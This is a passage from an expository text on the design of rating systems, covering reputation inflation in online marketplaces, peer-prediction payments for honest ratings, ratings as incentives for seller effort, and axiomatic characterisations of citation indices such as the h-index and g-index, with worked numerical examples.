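Investors sent 14 per cent less when they could only praise, a statistically significant difference. Their partners also returned less, but that difference was significant only in comparison with the negative-only groups. Part of the gap in trust may be an artefact, because the program recorded "no rating" whenever an investor sent nothing. In the positive-only groups, this looked the same as withholding praise, so some partners looked worse than they were. Still, a site that collects only "likes" has the same problem, because it cannot distinguish customers who disliked something from those who never tried it.

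### Grades that rise every year

Some ratings rise steadily even where nobody can retaliate. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied an online labour market where employers and workers cannot see each other's ratings before leaving their own. Over six years, the share of workers receiving the top rating of five stars rose from 33 to 85 per cent. In the published version, they report that ratings grew more positive in five marketplaces and conclude that the rise is not peculiar to one site.

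To check whether ratings rose because workers improved, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the stars an employer gave from the words in the review, then applied it to later reviews. The predicted stars rose much less than the actual ones. More than half of the increase in actual stars came from employers lowering their standards, and the true share may be higher because written praise can inflate too.

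For ten months, the site also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor other employers could see. The average private rating fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28 per cent gave four or more stars in public.

The researchers argue that a low grade does more damage when it is rare. If most workers have fives, a four marks someone as worse than most, so employers who once gave fours freely now hesitate and give fives instead. Fours then become rarer and even more damaging.

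The site then tested this by accident when it began publishing the private ratings in batches, so that workers could not tell who had given which rating. The ratings immediately started to rise, although the tone of the written comments barely changed. At that pace, the average would have reached the top of the scale in about seven years. Anonymity did not stop the rise, because employers still knew that a low rating could hurt the worker.

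### What inflation leaves for the function to work with

Suppose that employers give only fours and fives, and that 60 per cent give Priya a five while 40 per cent give Quentin a five. Their true means are 4.6 and 4.4. After years of inflation, 95 per cent give Priya a five and 90 per cent give Quentin a five, so the means are 4.95 and 4.90. Each worker needs about 50 ratings before the inflation, and 220 after it, for the gap to be twice its standard error, a common test of whether a difference is more than luck. The median does worse, because it is 5 for Priya and 4 for Quentin before the inflation but 5 for both after it.

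A long record can still be informative. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) used eBay data to estimate a model of how buyers decide what to rate, and found that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. That result depends on the model being right. A buyer comparing sellers with 99 and 100 per cent positive feedback does not make such a calculation.

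No choice between the mean and the median restores information that the grades no longer contain. The designer has to change something else:

- *The scale.* If most grades cluster at the top, the site can add distinctions there. In a randomised trial on an online labour market, verbal scales with several levels of praise reduced inflation and revealed more about the workers.
- *The input.* A site can use private ratings, complaints, repeat purchases or the share of silent customers. These work best while they have no visible consequences for the person rated, as the published private ratings showed.
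- *The comparison group.* Holtz and Fradkin suggest showing each score relative to other members' scores. A 4.8 would then appear as, say, the bottom third of hosts. As with a badge for the top tenth of sellers, a host could lose ground only because others improved.

A marketplace may have little incentive to make its scores more precise. Decker notes in *What's in an Airbnb Five-Star Rating?* (2022) that more than 71 per cent of American Airbnb listings displayed five stars in 2019. In Decker's model, giving the top rating to every adequate listing makes more listings acceptable to guests, which raises Airbnb's market share and profits.

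### Paying raters for honest reports

A site could instead pay raters to be honest, but it usually can't check what they experienced. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution called peer prediction, in which the site pays each rater according to how well their rating predicts another customer's.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, give the example of Alice, who hires a plumber from a population in which 80 per cent are good. Good plumbers do good work 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones do 15 per cent of the time. Before the visit, Alice expects good work with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75.

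Her own experience changes what she expects other customers to find. If the work is good, the probability that the plumber is good rises to 0.72/0.75 = 0.96, and the probability that the next customer gets good work rises to 0.87. If the work is bad, these probabilities fall to 0.32 and 0.39.

The site then pays Alice only if her report matches the other customer's. A matching "good" earns $1.54 and a matching "bad" earns $2.62. The larger payment for "bad" makes up for the fact that bad work is less common. If the other customer is honest, Alice can expect these payments:

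| Alice's experience | She reports "good" | She reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good work | 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34 | 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34 |
| Bad work | 0.39 × $1.54 = $0.60 | 0.61 × $2.62 = $1.60 |

She earns a dollar more by reporting honestly in either case. After bad work, she thinks the next customer is more likely than usual to have a bad experience, but not certain to. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

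Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If every customer always reports "bad", all reports match and each customer earns $2.62, almost twice the $1.40 that honest customers earn on average. If every customer always reports "good", each earns $1.54, which is also more than honesty pays. Neither pattern gives the site any information about the plumber. Jurca and Faltings show that every scheme of this kind with two grades and one comparison report has such uninformative equilibria, and that at least one of them pays better than honesty.

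Their remedy is to compare each report with at least three others and to reward near-agreement instead of unanimity. With four raters, a "good" earns $6.29 if exactly two of the other three also report "good", and a "bad" earns $12.37 if exactly two of the others report "bad". Unanimous reports earn nothing and a lone dissenter gets a tiny payment, so always giving the same report is no longer an equilibrium. Honest raters earn about $1.82 on average. A cheaper version, at about $1.30 per report, keeps the uninformative equilibria, but they pay slightly less than honest reporting.

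Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced another repair in 2013, which rewards raters for agreeing about the same item and penalises them for agreeing about different items. Two honest customers of the same plumber agree 80.5 per cent of the time, and honest customers of different plumbers agree 62.5 per cent of the time, so honest customers earn 18 points on average. Customers who always report "good" always agree in both cases, so they earn nothing. The site also doesn't need to know how common good plumbers are.

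Payments that deter a single rater from lying can still reward a large enough minority for colluding. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example with 100 raters, 40 of whom agree always to give the high report. A member of the group earns 0.92 points when the site compares the report with another member's and 0.52 on average when it compares it with an honest rater's. Members therefore average 0.68 points, compared with the 0.63 that everyone would average if all 100 were honest.

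The standard schemes also assume that raters care only about their average payment. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) points out that students who grade one another's work may care about a final letter grade instead of the exact score. Similarly, if Alice needs at least $2 to qualify for a bonus, she should report "bad" even after good work, because "good" can never earn her more than $1.54. The paper proposes schemes in which honesty is the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however much they value each increase.

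Even a scheme without these faults would have to outweigh raters' other motives for lying. Alice's honest report earns her only a dollar more than a lie, so if the plumber offers her $5 for praise, the site must multiply its payments by more than five. Bolton and colleagues note that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser did not consider raters who fear retaliation. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (2025) adds that the rated party may manipulate what the raters observe. For instance, an entrepreneur whose neighbours assess business skills can spend time impressing them instead of improving the business, and their reports will then all be honest but misleading.

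### Ratings that make sellers work harder

A rating is evidence about a seller, and it also gives the seller a reason to behave well. Tadelis illustrates this with a buyer who pays $15 for an item that costs the seller $5 to ship. A dishonest seller who cares only about this sale keeps the $15 and sends nothing. If a good record leads to another sale a month later, the seller can ship the item and earn $10 now, then cheat for $15 on the next sale. This is better than cheating immediately if the seller values a dollar next month at more than a third of a dollar today.

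Dellarocas (2003), in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, asked how much of a seller's record a site should publish to create this incentive. In the model, a seller offers one item at a time to buyers who bid what they expect it to be worth. Once paid, the seller decides whether to make an effort, and the buyer then rates the sale as positive or negative. The site stores N ratings, replaces one of them at random each time a new one arrives, and publishes how many are negative.

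Suppose a good item is worth $40 to buyers and a bad one nothing. Effort costs the seller $10 and cuts the chance of a bad item from 90 to 10 per cent. Without ratings, the seller never makes an effort, and buyers expect this, so they pay $4. With ratings, in the best equilibrium, sellers with no negative ratings always make an effort, so buyers pay them $36. Each negative rating lowers the price, because buyers then expect less effort from the seller.

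How large must the loss be? Effort reduces the chance of a negative by 80 percentage points, so it is worth $10 only if a negative costs the seller $10/0.8 = $12.50 in future revenue. If the site publishes only the latest rating, a negative lowers the next price by the full $12.50. If it publishes the last ten, a negative lowers the price by only $1.25, but it remains in the record for ten sales on average. The total is the same. (These figures assume that the seller values future sales almost as much as present ones.)

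Dellarocas finds that the maximum efficiency does not depend on N, the number of recent ratings shown, and that publishing the seller's whole history would not raise it. Some loss is unavoidable because an honest seller still disappoints one buyer in ten, and buyers cannot tell bad luck from cheating. The seller therefore loses an average of $1.25 per sale.

A small N becomes strictly better when sellers can open new accounts for free. The usual remedy is to start every newcomer with the worst possible record, which is N negatives. This costs an honest newcomer $125 when N = 10 and $12.50 when N = 1.

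A single rating works as well as a full history in the model because all sellers have the same known abilities and costs. One rating is almost useless for estimating quality, but these buyers don't need to estimate it, and ratings serve only to punish cheating. On a real site, where some sellers are careless or incompetent, a longer record also helps buyers avoid them.

The same difference explains why two papers treat silence in opposite ways. Dellarocas proves that a site maximises the seller's effort by counting missing ratings as positive, which is close to what eBay's automatic feedback now does. If half of the disappointed buyers stay silent, each negative must cost the seller $25 instead of $12.50, but negatives arrive half as often, so the best equilibrium is no less efficient, though it requires a larger profit margin. Counting silence as negative would punish honest sellers whenever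 satisfied customers didn't bother to leave a rating. Nosko and Tadelis count silence against the seller to identify which sellers are better. Silence is useful evidence for that, even though punishing a seller for each silent customer would be wasteful.

### The most informative score and the most motivating one

Johannes Hörner and Nicolas Lambert, in *Motivational Ratings* (2021), consider a worker whose ability is unknown and whose results depend on ability, effort and luck. The market pays the worker according to a rating, so the worker makes an effort to improve it. The rating that produces the most effort is a weighted sum of past results, but in general not the sum that gives the best estimate of ability.

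A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose a seller works in January and February, and in March buyers pay what they think the seller's ability is worth. Each month's result is ability plus effort plus luck, and ability varies as much across sellers as luck does across months. Buyers allow for the effort they expect, so it does not mislead them, but a seller who made less effort than expected would look less able.

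The best estimate of ability is the sum of the two results (after subtracting the expected effort) divided by three. One extra unit of effort in either month therefore raises the March price by a third of a dollar. Because the seller is impatient, she values the reward for January's effort half as much as the same reward for February's. The incentives are 1/6 for January and 1/3 for February, a total of 0.50.

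Now suppose the site hides the separate results and publishes a score that counts January's result half as much as February's. Buyers who see only this score get the best estimate of ability by multiplying it by 3/7. February's effort now earns 0.43 and January's earns 0.21, which the impatient seller values at 0.11, so the total rises to 0.54. If the cost of effort grows with its square, the seller's total effort rises by about 7 per cent. But the new score accounts for only 64 per cent of the variation in ability between sellers, compared with 67 per cent for the best estimate from the separate results.

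The site gets more effort from the seller by putting more weight on the month when the seller responds to it most. A time-weighted mean has a similar effect, even when old ratings are as good a guide to quality as new ones. Hörner and Lambert's best rating is more complicated, because the weight on a past result is the sum of two curves that fade at different speeds. A good result can even lower some of the worker's later ratings, as when an employee's record month becomes next year's target.

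The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied publishes both a lifetime score and a score for the last six months, and displays the recent one more prominently. They think this is meant to keep workers trying after they have earned a high average.

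## Citation indices and the axioms behind the h-index

Because citation counts have no upper limit, anyone who designs an index for scholars has to weigh a few highly cited papers against many modestly cited ones. For example, two invented authors, P and Q, have five papers each. P's papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations, and Q's have 25, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

The table applies six common indices to them. In the formulas, n is the number of papers, and x₁, x₂ and so on are their citation counts in decreasing order.

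| Index | Definition | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | n | 5 | 5 |
| Total citations | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 28 | 34 |
| Papers above a threshold | number of papers with at least 5 citations | 3 | 1 |
| Maximum | x₁ | 10 | 25 |
| h-index | largest k for which x_k ≥ k | 4 | 3 |
| g-index | largest k for which x₁ + … + x_k ≥ k² | 5 | 5 |

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005. P has four papers with at least 4 citations but not five with at least 5, so P's h-index is 4. Q's h-index is 3, and it would still be 3 if Q's most cited paper had 25,000 citations instead of 25.

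Leo Egghe proposed the g-index in 2006 to give highly cited papers more weight. It is the largest k for which the top k papers have at least k² citations in total, so a surplus on one paper can make up for a shortfall on the others. P's papers have 28 citations in total and Q's have 34. Both totals lie between 5² and 6², so neither g-index can exceed 5. The g-index is never lower than the h-index, because h papers with at least h citations each have at least h² in total. *A citation index bridging Hirsch's h and Egghe's g* (2025) proposes an index between the two.

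The g-index also depends on a convention about whether to add imaginary uncited papers to an author's record. Bouyssou and Marchant add them, so an author whose only paper has 100 citations gets a g-index of 10. Without them, the g-index cannot exceed the number of papers, and the same author gets 1.

Marchant (2008) argues in *An axiomatic characterization of the ranking based on the h-index* that the choice of how to rank authors depends on the ranking's purpose, so no ranking is objectively right. A university that wants to reward its permanent staff for effort might count papers, since professors can publish more by working harder but cannot produce a breakthrough that way. When hiring, it might count citations instead.

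### What monotonicity leaves open

Q's top paper has more citations than P's, but P's second paper has more than Q's. Neither dominates the other, so monotonicity does not restrict how they are ranked.

Gagolewski (2013) proves in *Scientific impact assessment cannot be fair* that if no citation record in a set dominates another, then for any ordering of the set, some monotonic index produces that ordering.

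If neither of two citation records P and Q is at least as good as the other paper by paper, a monotonic index can rank either one first. To rank Q first, the index gives 2 to every record that is at least as good as Q paper by paper, 1 to every other record that is at least as good as P, and 0 to the rest. Q then scores 2 and P scores 1. The index is monotonic because improving a record never lowers its score. Swapping the roles of P and Q ranks P first, and the same method can put a shortlist of ten such records in any order.

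Nobody would publish an index like that, but a committee with a favourite candidate can often get the same result by choosing a suitable index from the respectable ones. P beats Q by 3 to 1 if the committee counts papers with at least 5 citations, but Q beats P by 1 to 0 if it counts papers with at least 11. Defending one index over the others requires further axioms.

### Woeginger's theorem

Woeginger (2008), in *An axiomatic characterization of the Hirsch-index*, supplied the first such axioms for the h-index. He considers indices that are monotonic and take only whole values from 0 upwards. An author without papers must score 0, and adding uncited papers must not change a score. If f(x) is the score of a record x, and y is the record after a change, his three axioms are:

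- *A1*: adding a paper with exactly f(x) citations does not raise the score, so f(y) ≤ f(x).
- *B*: adding citations to a single paper, however many, raises the score by at most 1, so f(y) ≤ f(x) + 1.
- *D*: adding a paper with f(x) citations, and then giving every paper at least one more citation, raises the score, so f(y) > f(x).

The h-index satisfies all three axioms. P has an h-index of 4, and a new paper with 4 citations does not change it. If all six papers then gain a citation, they have 11, 9, 6, 5, 5 and 2, and the h-index rises to 5. Woeginger proved that no other index satisfies all three. Deineko and Woeginger (2009) give a short proof of a more general result in *A new family of scientific impact measures*. For the h-index, the proof runs as follows.

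First, an author with p cited papers cannot score more than p. A list of p uncited papers scores 0. Raising the papers one at a time to their final citation counts takes p changes, and by B each change adds at most 1.

A square record, with k papers of k citations each, must score exactly k. This is true for k = 0, where there are no papers. If it is true for k, adding another paper with k citations and then giving every paper one more citation produces the square record of size k + 1. This record scores more than k by D, and it cannot score more than k + 1 because it has only k + 1 papers. Scores are whole numbers, so it scores exactly k + 1.

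Now take any author with an h-index of k. The top k papers have at least k citations each, so they dominate the square record of size k and score at least k. There are only k of them, so they score exactly k. Every remaining paper has at most k citations. By A1, adding a paper with k citations does not raise the score, so by monotonicity adding one with fewer citations does not either. Monotonicity also prevents the score from falling, so the whole record scores k.

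P's papers with 10, 8, 5 and 4 citations dominate four papers with 4 citations each, so they must score 4. The paper with 1 citation does not change the score. Q's papers with 25, 3 and 3 citations must score 3.

The theorem needs all three axioms. The number of cited papers satisfies B and D but not A1. The maximum citation count satisfies A1 and D but not B, because one paper can raise an author's score from 1 to 1,000. An index that gives everyone 0 satisfies A1 and B but not D.

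### Changing the thresholds

An h-index of k requires k papers with at least k citations each, but the threshold could be a number other than k. Deineko and Woeginger define a family of indices, the generalised Kosmulski indices, each given by a non-decreasing list of thresholds s(1), s(2), s(3) and so on. An author's score is the largest k for which their k-th most cited paper has at least s(k) citations.

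Setting s(k) = k gives the h-index. Setting s(k) = k² gives an index that Marek Kosmulski proposed in 2006, on which P scores 2 and Q scores 1. Kosmulski argued that this index was more practical because fewer papers count towards the score, so there are fewer to check for correct authorship. If every threshold is 5, the index is the number of papers with at least 5 citations.

Each of these indices has its own version of Woeginger's theorem. Axiom B stays the same, while A1 and D change with the thresholds. For Kosmulski's index, the new paper in A1 has (f(x) + 1)² − 1 citations instead of f(x). An author who scores 2 could therefore add a paper with 8 citations and still score 2.

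Supporters of the h-index often argue that, unlike a count of highly cited papers, it needs no chosen threshold. Bouyssou and Marchant follow van Eck and Waltman in calling this an artefact, because someone had to choose the rule that a score of k requires k papers with k citations each. If it instead required k papers with 11k citations each, Q would score 1 and P would score 0.

Different multipliers might suit fields with different citation habits. The theorem gives no reason to prefer 1, the multiplier that produces the h-index, because that choice is already built into Woeginger's versions of A1 and D. With a multiplier of one half, two papers with 1 citation each would score 2, but A1 allows them at most 1. With a multiplier of 2, a single paper with 1 citation would score 0, but D requires it to score more than an empty record.

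### An objection to A1

Bouyssou and Marchant raise a related objection to A1, which compares f(x) with the citations of a new paper. An axiom should apply to any index, so f(x) could be a number of citations, a number of papers or the logarithm of something else. They liken this to comparing "pears and apples".

They imagine a university president who wants help choosing an index. The president can say whether more citations should always be better, and perhaps whether more papers should be. But the president can't say whether a new paper with f(x) citations should leave the score unchanged without knowing what f(x) means, and explaining f(x) already means choosing the index. D has the same fault.

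Twice the h-index ranks all authors exactly as the h-index does, but it violates A1. An author with four papers of 5 citations each has an h-index of 4 and a doubled score of 8. A new paper with 8 citations would raise the h-index to 5 and the doubled score to 10. Whether an index satisfies A1 therefore depends partly on its unit of measurement, which is irrelevant to who ranks above whom.

Deineko and Woeginger describe A1 as covering a new paper that is not substantially stronger than the current index. This description makes sense only if the index is already a kind of citation count. The theorem is still correct, and it identifies the h-index among indices whose scores are measured in that way, but it is weaker as an argument for choosing the h-index.

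The unit of the h-index is also hard to interpret. A square record of size k, meaning k papers with k citations each, has k² citations in total. Going from a square record of size 4 to one of size 5 therefore takes 9 more citations, while going from 40 to 41 takes 81. For this reason, Bouyssou and Marchant doubt that the simple definition of the h-index makes its values easy to understand.

### Conditions that only compare authors

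Conditions that mention only how authors rank relative to one another avoid this objection. Marchant found a set of six such conditions for the ranking by h-index, but admitted that the rationale for one of them, Condition H, was "extremely unclear". Suppose author F's position improves when one of F's papers goes from x − 1 to x citations, and author G's improves when one of G's papers goes from x to x + 1. Condition H requires F, with the paper at x citations, to tie with G without G's paper. The h-index satisfies this because both authors then have an h-index of x. It is hard to see why anyone would require this of a ranking without already having the h-index in mind.

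Bouyssou and Marchant later found a simpler set. A monotonic ranking that does not place all authors level is the ranking by h-index exactly when it satisfies these five conditions:

- *Worthless uncited papers*: an author with only uncited papers ties with an author who has no papers.
- *Tail independence*: suppose that two authors with some citations tie and have equally many papers. If both add the same paper, and it has no more citations than any paper they already have, they still tie.
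- *Square upwards*: a square record does not improve if its papers collect more citations.
- *Square rightwards*: a square record of size k does not improve if the author adds papers with at most k citations each.
- *Uniformity*: if the square record of one size ranks above the next smaller one, the same is true for every size.

The proof again reduces each author to a square record. By monotonicity and square upwards, P's top four papers tie with the square record of size 4, which has four papers with 4 citations each. By tail independence, they still tie after a paper with 1 citation is added to both records. By square rightwards and monotonicity, the square record with the added paper ties with the original square record. P therefore ties with the square record of size 4, and Q with the one of size 3.

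Larger squares must also rank strictly higher. If two neighbouring sizes tied, all squares would tie with an empty record by uniformity. Every author's record lies below some square, so all authors would tie, which the definition of a ranking excludes. With the conditions on zero and equal steps that Bouyssou and Marchant also use for the number of papers, the index is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant.

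The next table shows which indices satisfy these and some other conditions. Under weak independence, adding the same papers to two records may turn a lead into a tie but not into a deficit. The condition in the last row requires that author A rank at least as high as B if, for every k, A's k most cited papers have at least as many citations in total as B's.

| Condition | Papers | Papers with 5 or more citations | Total citations | Maximum | h-index | g-index |
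|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Weak independence | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Worthless uncited papers | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Tail independence | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Square upwards | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Square rightwards | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Uniformity | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
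| Running totals | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

Only the h-index satisfies all five conditions that characterise it, but several are difficult to defend on their own. Under one of these, square upwards, four papers with 4 citations each rank as high as four papers with 4,000 each. Bouyssou and Marchant call this a strong condition and conclude that the properties behind the h-index are hard to motivate.

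They find the count of papers above a threshold easier to justify. It follows from independence and the condition that all one-paper authors who rank above an author with no papers tie with one another. This condition is also strong, since it lets citations divide single papers into only two groups, but a reader can understand it without thinking about squares.

### Why the indices disagree about P and Q

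Although neither P nor Q dominates the other, the running-totals condition orders them. P's running totals are 10, 18, 23, 27 and 28, and Q's are 25, 28, 31, 33 and 34. Q is ahead at every point, so no ranking that satisfies the condition can put P first. Total citations and the maximum put Q first, and the g-index ties them. The h-index and the count of papers with at least 5 citations put P first, so both violate the condition.

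The condition implies that moving a citation from a less cited paper to a more cited one never harms an author. Moving 15 citations from P's four weaker papers to its top paper gives 25, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Adding six new citations across the last three papers then gives Q's record.

Choosing between P and Q therefore depends on how one regards those 15 citations. People who think science advances through rare discoveries will accept the move and prefer Q, while those who suspect that one hit owes much to luck or fashion will see four solid papers as better evidence of ability and may reject the condition.

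The condition is also central to Bouyssou and Marchant's characterisation of the g-index. They combine it with uniformity, a modified form of tail independence, the condition that uncited papers are worthless, and a limit on how much one paper can count. The limit requires a square record of size k to rank at least as high as a single paper with (k + 1)² − 1 citations. For example, four papers with 4 citations each must rank at least as high as one paper with 24.

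The g-index therefore gives credit for concentrated citations without letting one paper determine the whole score. However, its conditions are not much easier to justify than those of the h-index. Bouyssou and Marchant also found no empirical evidence that clearly favoured either index over a simpler one with a fixed threshold.

### Characterisations without monotonicity

Other theorists have asked whether monotonicity is necessary to single out the h-index. Quesada (2009), in *More axiomatics for the Hirsch index*, proves that it is not, and his indices need not take whole values. One of his characterisations uses three axioms:

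- If all n papers have citations, the score is at most n. It is also at least n or the citation count of the least cited paper, whichever is smaller.
- Suppose that an author already has the highest score possible with n papers. An expanded record with one more paper can score higher only if it has gained more citations than the author had cited papers.
- If adding a paper leaves the score unchanged, adding a further paper with no more citations than that one also leaves it unchanged.

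P's top four papers have at least 4 citations each, so by the bounds they score exactly 4, the most that four papers can score. Adding a fifth paper with 4 citations does not raise the score, because it brings only as many new citations as there are cited papers. The bounds prevent it from lowering the score. By the last axiom, adding a paper with 1 citation also makes no difference, so P scores 4.

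*An axiomatization of the Hirsch-index without adopting monotonicity* (Hwang, 2013) replaces monotonicity with a condition called expansion consistency and then needs only two of Woeginger's axioms. A second version uses a mirror-image condition, contraction consistency.

These theorems show that monotonicity can follow from other axioms, but they will not persuade anyone who rejects monotonicity. The h-index is monotonic, so anyone who wants uncited papers to lower a score must also reject one of Quesada's axioms. Quesada also bounds the score directly by numbers of papers and citations, so Bouyssou and Marchant's complaint about A1 applies to his bounds as well.

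In *A symmetry axiom for scientific impact indices* (2008), Woeginger instead required an index to treat papers and citations alike. Quesada explains the axiom as a reflection. The reflected record lists how many papers have at least one citation, at least two, and so on. For P, this gives 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The axiom requires the original and reflected records to have the same score, and P and its reflection both have an h-index of 4.

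Symmetry alone does not single out the h-index, because total citations also satisfy it, as both of P's lists add up to 28. The number of papers and the maximum citation count violate it, since reflection swaps them. One can also question whether an extra paper and an extra citation should be interchangeable, since authors have far more control over how many papers they write than over how often they are cited.

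### Breaking ties

The h-index often produces ties because many authors share the same small whole number. Bibliometricians have proposed dozens of variants, and Bouyssou and Marchant cite a meta-analysis covering 37 of them.

In *An axiomatization of the iterated h-index and applications to sport rankings*, Béal, Ferrières and colleagues (2016) study a variant that applies the h-index repeatedly. They compute an author's h-index, remove the papers that produced it, and repeat with the rest until no cited papers remain. This gives (4, 1) for P and (3, 1, 1) for Q. They compare authors by the first number and use the later ones only to break ties.

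Five axioms single out this index. An author with a single citation must get (1). Adding citations to the top group of papers, whose size is the first number, must not change the result. Multiplying every paper's citations by c and then making c copies of each paper must multiply every number in the result by c. Papers with few citations must not affect the earlier numbers. Removing the top groups must delete their numbers and leave the others unchanged.

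Under the rule for citations to the top group, an author with four papers of 100 citations each gets (4), which ranks below P's (4, 1). P ranks higher because of a fifth paper with a single citation, while the other author's 400 citations count for no more than 16 would. The iterated index distinguishes more authors than the h-index does, but it doesn't always rank them as a reader would expect.

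Béal and colleagues also apply the index to sport, treating each win as a paper and the number of matches won by the beaten opponent as that paper's citations. Ranking the 2015 French football league by this index would move Rennes from 9th to 15th and reduce its television money by about 3 million euros.

If an author's papers are drawn as bars from most to least cited, the h-index is the side of the largest square that fits under the bars. *Characterisation of the χ-index and the rec-index* (Levene, Fenner and Bar-Ilan, 2019) uses the largest rectangle instead. The rec-index is the rectangle's area, and the χ-index is the square root of that area. P's largest rectangle has an area of 16, from either two papers with at least 8 citations each or four with at least 4. Q's has an area of 25, from a single paper with 25 citations. The χ-index therefore ranks Q above P, by 5 to 4.

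The rec-index is the only index that satisfies three axioms: monotonicity, *uniform citation* and *uniform equivalence*. Uniform citation requires that an author whose papers all have equally many citations have a score equal to total citations. Uniform equivalence requires that any other author have the same score as some record of equally cited papers that the author's record dominates. By monotonicity and uniform citation, the score is at least the area of every rectangle under the bars. By uniform equivalence, it equals the area of one of these rectangles, so it is the area of the largest.

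Unlike the iterated h-index, the rec-index uses citations above the square. Four papers with 100 citations each have a rectangle of 400, compared with P's 16. The χ-index can also take non-integer values. It is 4.47 for four papers with 5 citations each and 4 for four papers with 4 each. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) also allows non-integer values so that ties are less frequent.

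Authors with very different citation records can have the same rec-index. One paper with 100 citations, ten papers with 10 each and a hundred papers with 1 each all have a rec-index of 100, while their h-indices are 1, 10 and 1. Levene and colleagues suggest reporting two versions of the index, one for rectangles at least as tall as they are wide and one for the rest. In a large set of Google Scholar records, 93 per cent of the researchers whose χ-index was well above their h-index had tall rectangles, which come from a few highly cited papers.

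The rec-index also ranks authors independently of the scale of citations. If every paper had twice as many citations, every author's rec-index would double and the ranking would stay the same. The h-index ranking, however, would change. P would have papers with 20, 16, 10, 8 and 2 citations, and Q would have papers with 50, 6, 6, 4 and 2. Both would have an h-index of 4, so P would lose the lead even though both authors' citations had grown by the same factor.

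## Additive citation indices and comparison across fields

Bouyssou and Marchant (2011), in *Ranking scientists and departments in a consistent manner*, use two publication records to show how the h-index violates independence. One author has four papers with 4 citations each, and another has three papers with 6 each, so their h-indices are 4 and 3. If each publishes another paper that receives 6 citations, both have an h-index of 4. If each then publishes one more such paper, the first author stays at 4 and the second rises to 5, so their order reverses even though both added papers with the same citation counts.

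The second author had well-cited papers but too few of them, so each new paper raised the h-index. The first author needs five papers with at least 5 citations each to reach an h-index of 5, and two new ones are not enough.

### From scientists to departments

Such reversals cause more trouble when a university pools its scientists' papers to rank departments. Suppose department 1 has two scientists like the first author, each with an h-index of 4, and department 2 has two like the second, each with an h-index of 3. Department 1 as a whole has eight papers with 4 citations each, which gives it an h-index of 4, while department 2 has six papers with 6 citations each, which gives it an h-index of 6. Department 2 therefore ranks higher, even though its scientists rank lower individually.

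Bouyssou and Marchant consider two conditions that link the rankings. *Consistency*, which is related to the condition on merged groups of voters, applies when the members of two departments of equal size can be paired so that each member of the first ranks at least as high as their partner in the second. The first department must then rank at least as high as the second, and strictly higher if any of its members ranks strictly higher than their partner. *Totality* requires two departments of equal size to tie if their pooled papers have the same citation counts.

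If the h-index ranks the scientists, no ranking of departments can satisfy both consistency and totality. Let F be a record of four papers with 4 citations each and G a record of three papers with 6 each, and let F+ and G+ be these records with the two extra papers, which have 6 citations each. Suppose one department has two scientists with records F and G+, and another has two with records G and F+. Each department has four papers with 4 citations and five with 6, so totality requires a tie. But F has a higher h-index than G (4 against 3), and G+ has a higher one than F+ (5 against 4), so consistency requires the first department to rank higher. The same argument works against any index that violates independence.

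One can avoid the conflict by giving up totality. Adding up the members' h-indices, which gives 9 for the first department and 7 for the second, respects consistency but ranks two identical piles of papers differently. This is defensible, since a department in which one scientist wrote ten good papers and a colleague wrote none may deserve a different rank from one in which both wrote five. Bouyssou and Marchant accept this, but point out that almost everyone who ranks departments pools the papers.

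*Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* defends the h-index. An index that rewards a balance between many papers and many citations has to violate independence by treating the same new paper differently in different records, because the paper supplies what one author lacks and another already has. This defence is reasonable for individual scientists but weaker for pooled departments, where a record can become more balanced without anybody writing a paper.

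### Why independence leads to sums

Marchant (2008), in *Score-based bibliometric rankings of authors*, studies rankings that satisfy independence. A scoring rule gives each paper a value and ranks authors by the sum. The value can depend on the paper's citations, journal and number of authors, but the same function applies to all authors. The rule ranks authors by total citations if each paper's value is its citation count, and by number of papers if every paper has the value 1.

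Marchant considers rankings that do not rate all authors equally and in which more citations never harm an author with a single paper. Such a ranking is a scoring rule exactly when it satisfies independence and *Archimedeanness*. Archimedeanness means that if one record is better than another, enough copies of that advantage outweigh any fixed disadvantage elsewhere. A ranking that compares authors by their single most cited paper, and uses their other papers only to break ties, satisfies independence. It is not a scoring rule, because no number of papers with 99 citations can make up for one with 100.

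We can find the values by using a paper with one citation as the unit and comparing other papers with several units. If a paper with 20 citations ranks above seven units but below eight, its value lies between 7 and 8. If two such papers rank between 15 and 16 units, the value of each lies between 7.5 and 8, and comparing more copies narrows the range further. Independence guarantees that adding the same papers to both sides does not change the ranking, and Archimedeanness guarantees that a finite number of units is enough to outrank any paper.

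Multiplying all the values by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding a constant can change it, because doing so rewards authors for every extra paper. Marchant overlooked this in the original theorem and later corrected it with Bouyssou.

The theorem leaves the value function open, as Macé's theorem on additive voting rules did before further axioms singled out range voting. Marchant adds conditions that restrict it:

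- *Transferability*: if an author has two papers in the same journal with equally many authors, it does not matter which of them receives the next citation. The value then rises by the same amount with each citation. If uncited papers are also worth nothing, each paper's value is proportional to its citations.
- *No reward for association*: suppose three scientists have each written one paper alone, and then agree to put all three names on every paper. Each now has three papers with three authors. Their positions must not change, so a paper with three authors is worth a third of a paper with one.

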